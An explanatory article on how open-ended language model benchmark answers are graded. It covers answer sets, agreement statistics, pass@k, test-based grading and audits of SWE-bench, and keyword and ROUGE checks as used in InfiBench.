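# What counts as a correct open-ended answer in language model benchmarks, and how the choice of grader changes the results

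## Why an open-ended question can have many correct answers

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare models, and researchers use them to track progress. Scoring is easy when every question has one right answer in one wording. But many questions people ask language models are open-ended, which means the reply is free text or code, and several quite different replies may deserve full marks.

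An open-ended question can have correct answers that appear to contradict each other. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 questions based on comments that programmers left on each other's proposed code changes on GitHub. In one comment, a reviewer asked why a change had replaced `[]` with `at` for lookups in a C++ `std::map`, a structure that stores values under keys. Both return the same value if the key is in the map, but if the key is missing, `at` raises an error while `[]` adds a new entry without warning. If someone asks whether the choice makes any difference, "yes, if the key is missing" and "no, if the key is present" are both correct. *RubberDuckBench* treats these answers as equivalent, whereas a program that looked for the word "yes" would accept only the first. The benchmark's point scheme does, however, penalise an answer that wrongly denies any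 difference.

### Benchmarks, graders and reference answers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match between the final answer and the stored one.

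The grader is the program, language model or person that assigns the score. Its instructions count as part of it, since the same model can reach different verdicts under different instructions. A single task can have several graders. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes an example task in which a model must fix a login flaw. Tests check that the program now rejects an empty password, and a language model assesses the quality of the code.

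A reference answer is one that the benchmark stores with the question and treats as correct. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task and running it through the graders, because a passing reference answer proves that the task can be solved and that the graders are set up properly. Even then, the graders may still reject other good answers.

Exact match has been the usual way to grade answers against a reference. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else, although free response was the most common answer format. Language models graded answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%. The review covers papers up to 2024, and practice has changed quickly since. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes called using a language model as a judge the dominant way to evaluate language models.

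### The answer set

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the grader's problem in formal terms. Let Q be a question and R the response that a model generates. Let S be the set of all possible outputs of finite length. Somewhere inside S lies the answer set A_Q, which holds every output that deserves to count as a correct answer to Q. Grading then means deciding one thing:

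Is R a member of A_Q?

The definition assumes that every response is either right or wrong, so A_Q has a clear boundary. That assumption is harder to defend in some of the cases below.

If only one string correctly answers a question, the grader can simply compare the response with that string. If many strings are correct and the benchmark stores only one, string matching rejects all the others. A large set of correct answers can still be easy to grade. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any odd number, which has infinitely many correct answers, but a grader can check each response by dividing it by two. Mathematical expressions are nearly as easy to grade, because software can often work out that two formulas are equal. Grading is harder when nobody can list the correct answers and no short rule identifies them, as with an explanation of a software bug in ordinary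 English.

Multiple-choice tests traditionally avoid the problem of many correct answers by showing one member of A_Q beside one or more wrong answers and accepting only that member. But they test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, not whether it can produce one, and the options themselves can reveal which is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where each question has two options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge where guessing would score 10%.

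A multiple-choice question can have more than one correct answer once its options are removed. For the same study, two annotators reviewed 800 MMLU-Pro questions that had passed an automatic screen for making sense without their options. They agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer, not counting paraphrases. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 126 of 198 met the same criteria. Many of the MMLU-Pro questions that failed were in law, psychology and history. More than a third of the questions failed even though they were exam questions written with a particular answer in mind.

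### Where the extra answers come from

The most familiar reason a question can have many correct answers is paraphrase. If a developer asks why a Python program stops with a `KeyError`, "`config` has no key named `port`" and "the `port` entry is missing from `config`" describe the same fault, and there are unlimited other ways to word it. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes by their relation to the reference, and calls paraphrases like these "equivalent".

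Other correct answers differ in substance as well as wording. To remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the order, a programmer can write `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` or loop through the list and record the values seen so far. Yotkova and colleagues call such answers "alternative-correct" and give the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, which two people can answer correctly without naming any of the same cities. A benchmark cannot list every program that removes duplicates, but it can store all the correct answers to a question when there are few enough. The reference answers in *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, come in three formats: a single answer, any one of a list, or any K of a list.

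A question can also have several correct answers because it leaves out context. The correct reply to the `std::map` question, for example, depends on whether the key is present. *Are They All Good?* (2025), a study of faulty reasoning in code generation, describes a vague requirement involving `os.sep`, Python's name for the character that separates folders in a file path. A model might reasonably respond by deleting all consecutive separators, which is not the result the requirement's author intended. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on the command line, found tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it. The tests check only one location, so a sound script saved elsewhere fails.

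In the notation above, the answer set might be written A_{Q,c}, because it depends on a context c as well as on the question. When c is unknown, a lenient grader can accept an answer that is right in any plausible context, while a stricter one can accept only what is right in the context the benchmark's author had in mind. The same reply may therefore pass with one grader and fail with the other, even when nobody disputes how the software behaves. Anthropic's remedy is to describe the task fully enough that everything the grader checks is clear. That helps, but it does not always leave only one correct answer. For example, Mohammed and colleagues tie each question to a project, a version of its code and a line number, but in the `std::map` case the surrounding code never looks up a missing key, so both conditional replies remain true.

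The correct answer to a programming question can depend on the software version, which changes over time. In Python 2 the expression `7 / 2` gives 3, and in Python 3 it gives 3.5. The one-line method for removing duplicates relies on dictionaries keeping their entries in order, which Python has guaranteed only since version 3.7. A developer who asks about either may not think to mention the version. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of when a coding model should ask for clarification, lists version and environment among six kinds of information that a GitHub issue may contain or lack. The others are the error itself, the steps that reproduce it, the expected behaviour, implementation details and outside references. A reference answer can also become wrong over time. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a general-knowledge example in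 which a grader that relied on out-of-date references gave a correct answer zero.

The last reason is that researchers disagree about how much an answer must contain. Suppose a function can raise three kinds of error, a developer asks which, and the model names two. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on long audio recordings, gives no credit for an incomplete answer when the question calls for an exhaustive list. Feng and colleagues' grader gives a partial answer a base score of 0.6 when the evidence it has retrieved is inconclusive. An answer can also say too much, for example by naming all three errors and then adding a false remark about a fourth. Yotkova and colleagues rank such an answer below an incomplete one that contains nothing false, and they rank a complete answer with accurate extras above both. They let users swap neighbouring classes in this ranking to suit an application.

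The function itself doesn't determine which of these conventions to use. A developer about to write error-handling code needs all three names, but one who wants a hint may be happy with two. The assumption of a definite A_Q looks weakest here. Anthropic likewise notes that experts may disagree on whether a research summary is comprehensive.

### Two kinds of mistake

A grader's own answer set is every answer it would pass, and the grader is wrong wherever that set differs from A_Q. A false fail is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong, and a false pass is a wrong answer that it marks correct.

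Feng and colleagues counted false passes and false fails on 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators had judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match failed 48 of the correct answers and passed none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, failed only 19 correct answers but passed 2 wrong ones. The overall score was therefore 82% by human judgement, 48% by exact match and 70% by the looser rule. False passes and false fails offset each other in the total, so a grader can produce a plausible score while misjudging many individual answers.

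### Measuring agreement

To find out how often a grader errs, researchers compare its verdicts with those of a second grader, usually a person. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, p_o, the share of answers to which both give the same verdict:

p_o = (joint passes + joint fails) / number of answers

This can flatter a poor grader. Chandak and colleagues point out that if 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that passes everything without reading it reaches 70% agreement with the truth. Chance-corrected measures therefore subtract the agreement that two graders would reach by luck, p_e, and divide by the most they could have gained over luck. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi have the same form:

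κ or π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two measures differ in how they estimate luck. If one grader passes a share p of the answers and the other a share q, then

for kappa, p_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

for pi, p_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

Kappa uses each grader's own pass rate to estimate chance agreement, while pi assumes that both graders share one rate. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 answers. If their 40 disagreements split evenly and each passes 50 answers, kappa and pi are both 0.20. If the same grader is instead the lenient one in all 40 disagreements, so that it passes 70 answers and the other passes 30, pi stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because a grader's score should not improve when it is consistently too generous. Norman and colleagues use kappa as their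 main measure.

Both can fall a long way below the agreement rate when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Take two graders who each pass 90 of 100 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 84 of 100 answers, so p_o = 0.84. If each had passed nine answers in ten at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, and pi is the same because the pass rates are equal. Kappa is low because the graders rarely agreed on which answers to fail. In the table, at least one grader failed 18 answers, but both failed only 2 of them. If each grader had passed 50 answers, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

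Real data can also combine high agreement with low kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials by whether they assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. Nearly all the trials had assigned individuals. Observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of language models as medical graders, cites a milder case, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on one dataset. Kappa can even be negative when all the agreement falls on one verdict, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates. If two graders marked 100 answers, both passed 90 of them, and each passed five that the other failed, kappa would be about −0.05.

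Statisticians disagree about how to read such results. Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as a paradox and recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which came to 0.881 on their trials. Norman and colleagues argue that the problem is the agreement rate, which they say overstates how well a grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the worked example, the low kappa means that the sample offers little evidence that the graders recognise the same wrong answers. With so few fails, the sample could hardly offer much, so the low kappa does not prove either grader incompetent. A sample with more wrong answers would be a better test.

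Benchmark users often care more about which model ranks highest than about single verdicts. Rank correlation measures how similarly two gradings order the same models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that the two gradings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each model's two ranks and penalises large differences more heavily. If one grader orders four models A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.8. Two graders can have a high rank correlation without a high agreement rate. For example, a harsh grader that halved every model's score would disagree with a fair one on many answers but still rank the models identically.

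### Five views of correctness

Benchmark designers use five main methods to decide which answers belong in A_Q. The first is to run tests, so that an answer is correct if its code behaves as required. The second is to look for key facts with a keyword match or a similar text rule. Both are fixed checks that run without a language model. The third is answer matching, in which a language model decides whether the answer says the same thing as the reference answer. The fourth is a rubric, which lists the requirements for one particular question and the points each is worth. The grader awards the points for each requirement separately. The fifth relies on the judgement of a reader or a language model with no correct answer to consult, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls reference-free. This grader may score each answer alone or choose the better of two, which is a pairwise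 comparison.

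## Grading by running tests

Researchers usually grade code by running it, on the view that code is correct if it behaves correctly, however it is written. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that two very different programs can do the same thing, so resemblance to a reference answer is weak evidence of whether a program works. The two ways of removing duplicates described above share hardly any text, but both turn `[3, 1, 3]` into `[3, 1]`, so both pass a test that expects `[3, 1]`.

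Correct patches, or changes to existing software, vary in the same way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 had different code from the developer's own patch, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out in its *Research Update* (2025) that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Anyone who reruns the tests on the same code with the same software versions should get the same result.

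### From specification to verdict

The model starts with a specification of what the code should do. In HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the specification is a short English description and the first line of a function, which gives the function's name and inputs. In SWE-bench, it is a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before anyone addressed the issue.

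The grader then puts the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed versions of Python and other software. Isolation matters because code can interfere with its own grading. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, in which the patched interpreter helped to grade its own test results.

Next, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. Each test performs an action, such as calling a function with a given input, and compares the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each SWE-bench task. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the patch has not broken anything else.

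Hiding the tests measurably changes the results. Wu and colleagues review an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 tasks. Of the 229 patches that passed tests generated by another program, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the model revised its patches using the results of the generated tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of the 251 (25.5%) failed the withheld ones.

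Finally, the grader reads the results and gives a verdict. In SWE-bench a patch passes only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test out of fifty gets the same verdict as a patch that fails all fifty. Errors in reading the results can also change the verdict. Wu and colleagues report that an audit called UTBoost corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and that this correction alone changed the outcome for 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified, two overlapping subsets of the benchmark.

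### Counting several attempts with pass@k

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because its output is partly random. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The usual way to estimate it comes from the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced HumanEval. The researcher generates n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. Then

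pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its tasks.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 pass. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so Chen and colleagues' formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues' formula is preferable because the simpler one underestimates pass@5 on average. If the model fails all ten attempts at a second task, its average over the two tasks is 0.15 for pass@1 and about 0.46 for pass@5 using Chen and colleagues' formula.

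A high pass@5 is useful to someone who can tell which of the five attempts works. Pass@5 is more sensitive than pass@1 to faulty tests, since a wrong program has more chances to pass. If only one of ten attempts passes, and that program is wrong, the task still scores 0.1 on pass@1 and 0.5 on pass@5.

### Wrong code that passes

Tests check a program on only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, where a function had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed because the elements happened to come out in the right order on HumanEval's few test inputs.

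To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus. For each task, they asked ChatGPT for about 30 inputs, including difficult cases. A program then made about 1,000 more by slightly changing these, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the reference answer and the model's code on every input and compared the outputs. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote conditions that a valid input must meet, because code that mishandles an invalid input isn't necessarily wrong. The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6.

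Nearly all of the 26 models they tested scored lower on HumanEval+, and some changed places. These are the percentages of tasks that four models of the time solved with a single attempt:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

Neither of the last two models beat ChatGPT on the original tests, but both did on the larger set. Which tests were used mattered more than how many. On a selection averaging about 16 tests per task, chosen largely for catching other models' errors, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full set.

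Extra tests of this kind take their expected outputs from a reference answer, so an error in that answer can make the tests wrong too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference answers (11%). One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests revealed the mistake.

Test quality has remained a problem. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks published from 2014 to 2025 and found that 85.0% took no steps to make their verdicts reliable, such as making sure that the tests exercised most of the code.

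Estimates of how many wrong patches pass SWE-bench vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one GPT-4 system, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The review also cites PatchDiff, a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Wu and colleagues report that 68 of the study's 877 passing patches failed when its researchers ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written.

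The PatchDiff researchers also generated new tests to find where the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' own. They flagged 260 patches and inspected 77 of them by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The requirements often didn't settle which behaviour was right, so even code could not always be graded as correct or incorrect.

The largest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for the parts of each program that the fix affected. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the developer's patch, and more tests to catch any that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), whereas UTBoost's extra tests had rejected only 105 of them. The leading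 system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

How many of the 2,184 patches are wrong depends on whether the new tests check for the right behaviour. In one task, an issue asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The developer's patch converted the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, which rejected 25 patches that lacked the conversion. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so whether these patches count as wrong may depend on how strict the reader is.

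Wu and colleagues point out that if a program must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that pass. The new test can remove false passes but also create false fails. Yu and colleagues checked for false fails and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required programs to match details of the developer's patch. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the figures above.

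### Correct code that fails

A test is too narrow if it requires a particular name, message or design that the task never mentioned. OpenAI describes a task from the Python tool pylint that involved adding type information to diagrams. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a model that uses another name or doesn't write such a function fails before any test of the diagrams runs.

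OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark, partly because of a new audit. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved any of these 138 in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

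They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required unstated details of the solution, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out. One such task came from a change that resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% of them that were flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those flawed tasks number about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if every task outside the audit was sound. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

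OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the solutions in training. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the developer's patch, or details of the task description, for some tasks. This makes narrow tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the developer's solution can meet an unstated requirement. In one case the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it.

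Scores have kept rising since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the top score on SWE-bench Verified as 97.0% on September 1, 2026. That system failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. The score alone can't show whether the system remembered the hidden details, whether it guessed them from the project's conventions, or whether the engineers were too pessimistic about some tasks.

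OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an independent audit of the whole benchmark, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had narrow tests.

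### Test verdicts and maintainers' decisions

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, look for more than working code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares their decisions with test results. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

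Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' maintainer scores were 34.9 percentage points lower than their test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the inconsistency in their decisions.

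Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting each patch: it didn't do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. Only the first two mean that the program misbehaves, so not every rejected patch was a false pass. The reasons also varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the newer model's patches fell short only on quality.

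METR's comparison was hard on the models in one respect, since they had a single attempt and could not revise their work after review, whereas people in real projects usually can. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though they would normally expect a good patch to include tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This rate is far lower than in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where narrow tests are most likely to turn up. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

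METR's smaller 2025 study shows how much work can remain after the tests pass. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of the attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and considered none ready to merge. Of those four, one lacked part of the core functionality, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that each would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the whole task.

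### Better tests and separate measures

People who favour tests can reply that most of these faults lie in particular tests rather than in the method. SWE-bench took its tests from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for evaluating models. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, takes this approach. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks, with hand-written tests that check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation.

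Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, as reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It drew 30 tasks at random from both and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. However, Datacurve was assessing its own product, and the language model's verdicts may also contain errors.

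Good tests are hard to write, and so far automation has helped only partly. Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest evaluates generated tests on 619 tasks. The best set-up wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developer's fix for 59.3% of the tasks. Its tests also judged every other patch in the sample correctly for only 9.2% of the tasks. A verdict counted as correct if it agreed with the original benchmarks' tests, which may themselves be wrong.

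The reply to complaints about code quality is to measure it separately. Kadam scores correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security without combining them, because improving one can worsen another. On this view, a maintainer who rejects working code for its style has not shown that the tests were wrong. This is a fair answer to the complaints about style and documentation, but it doesn't address the patches that broke other code, which should have failed a correctness test.

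FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company Cognition, instead measures whether a patch is good enough to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers style and project conventions as well as behaviour. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

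### Answers that cannot run

Better tests don't help when the answer is an explanation, a diagnosis or a piece of advice. METR gives the example of documentation, which is ordinary prose, so its quality is hard to test. InfiBench, a benchmark of programming questions, uses unit tests for only some of its answers.

Sometimes a grader can check part of an explanation by running code. If a model says that `7 / 2` gives 3.5 in Python 3, one line of code will confirm it. But running code can't check the model's account of why the language's designers changed the result, or its recommendation of one library over another.

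A benchmark designer could ask for a fix instead of a diagnosis and test the fix, but that changes the question. If the developer's program stops because `config` has no entry for `port`, a model could make the failing lookup fall back on a default port number. The program would then run and could pass a test for the crash, but the developer still wouldn't know why the entry was missing.

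## Grading by keywords and other hand-written text checks

A program can still search the text of an answer that it can't run. An expert writes down in advance what a correct answer should contain, and the program looks for it. For example, a good diagnosis of the missing `port` entry will almost certainly mention `port`. Such a check takes almost no compute, returns the same result every time, and uses a rule that anyone can read. But the expert has to anticipate answers that nobody has written yet.

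### Word overlap

The simplest text checks need only a reference answer, and measure how many words it shares with the model's answer. BLEU, a score from machine translation, uses sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, p_n is the share of the answer's sequences that also appear in the reference. The usual formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for short answers. If the answer has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

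ROUGE, a family of scores from text summarisation, measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference.

Both scores can favour a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose the reference is "the port entry is missing from config":

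| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| "config has no key named port" (correct) | 0 | 0.14 |
| "the port entry is present in config" (wrong) | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The correct answer shares two words with the reference but no sequence longer than one word, so its BLEU score is zero. The wrong answer copies most of the reference but changes the one word that determines whether it is correct.

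Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SoTaNa*, tested nine models on 420 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One user asked how to get a file's extension, such as "txt", in PHP. The reference answer was just `pathinfo()`, a function name, between two HTML tags that mark it as code. Five models recommended `pathinfo()`. Two recommended `explode()`, which splits text at a chosen character and can also do the job. The other two only repeated the question or the instructions. All nine answers scored 0 on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. The tags may explain the zeros on ROUGE-L, since a program that splits text only at spaces would treat the tags and the function name as one word, which no answer contained.

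Shi and colleagues also had ten volunteers with programming experience rate the models' answers to 50 of the questions. The volunteers gave LLaMA-30B an average accuracy rating of 0.70 and the smaller LLaMA-7B 0.02. On the full set of questions, the smaller model had the higher BLEU score, 0.95 out of 100 compared with 0.66.

Word overlap works better with several full-length references. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) used BLEU to choose between two chatbot answers to each of about 900 user requests. With five references written by language models, BLEU picked the user's preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A large reward model, which is a language model trained to predict human preferences, scored 75.6% according to the paper's introduction and 77.6% according to its results section.

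BLEU's success rate depended heavily on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a weak model, it fell to 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. Chang and colleagues measured which of two answers people preferred, but grading a benchmark may also require checking whether the better answer is correct.

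For the PHP question, searching for the word `pathinfo` would have worked better than either score. It would have passed the five models that recommended the function and failed the two that repeated their prompts. It would also have failed both `explode()` answers, unless the expert had thought to allow them. The same search would wrongly pass an answer that Shi and colleagues use to illustrate "significant inaccuracies" on their rating scale. That answer recommends `pathinfo()` but says it returns the extension directly, when it normally returns an array of details about the file.

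### How InfiBench works

*InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around checks of this kind, with 234 Stack Overflow questions covering 15 programming languages. The researchers avoided using a language model as the grader because of the cost and concerns about privacy and bias. The project's leaderboard lists no models newer than mid-2024, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the design shows in detail what hand-written checks can do.

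The researchers began with questions that had an answer accepted by the person who asked and at least three answers with positive votes. From these, they kept fairly recent questions with many views. Five experts, each responsible for one area such as data science, selected questions and rewrote them in the short, direct style people use with chatbots. For each question, the expert chose one or more of four checks and wrote the criteria, using highly voted answers as a guide. The experts also read each other's work and discussed disputed cases.

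| Check | Share of questions | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 57.41% | Searches the answer for words or patterns |
| Unit tests | 19.26% | Runs the code in the answer |
| Blank filling | 12.22% | Checks the words that the model puts into a template |
| Text similarity | 11.85% | Calculates a ROUGE score against a shortened human answer |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some questions use more than one check. They seem to describe the 270 questions that the experts first drafted, since they correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 270 (155, 52, 33 and 32) but not out of the final 234. *InfiCoder-Eval* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the other 36 were removed. The researchers dropped seven because correct answers took many forms and the similarity scores hardly separated one model's answers from another's. They also dropped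 every question on Kotlin, Swift and VBA, because more than half of them had the same problem. The final benchmark therefore probably relies less on text similarity than the table suggests.

Each question is worth one point, which the expert can divide among several keywords by giving them weights. If four keywords have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the first earns 0.4 points (2 out of a total weight of 5) and each of the others earns 0.2. An answer that contains the first keyword and one other scores 0.6. The expert can also accept alternatives, ignore capitalization or search for a pattern instead of an exact word.

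For text similarity, the expert chooses a range of ROUGE scores and the program converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. In one question the range runs from 0.30 to 0.51, so an answer with a ROUGE score of 0.40 earns

(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.51 − 0.30) ≈ 0.48

An answer below the range earns nothing and one above it earns the full point. On that scale, the wrong answer about `config` in the earlier example would earn the full point and the correct one would earn nothing.

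### Answers the experts did not foresee

One InfiBench question concerns Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages with short class names. The user wanted the Tailwind equivalent of the ordinary CSS selector `div.section > div`, which is used to style elements immediately inside another element. The expert's rule required a pattern of the form `&…>…`, which appears in two highly voted human answers.

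GPT-4 replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and suggested an ordinary CSS rule that applies Tailwind's styles with the `@apply` command. The answer contained `>` but not `&`, so it scored zero. The workaround would style the right elements, but the score is strict but defensible because the answer uses the CSS that the user already knew, and Tailwind had offered a direct way since version 3.1.

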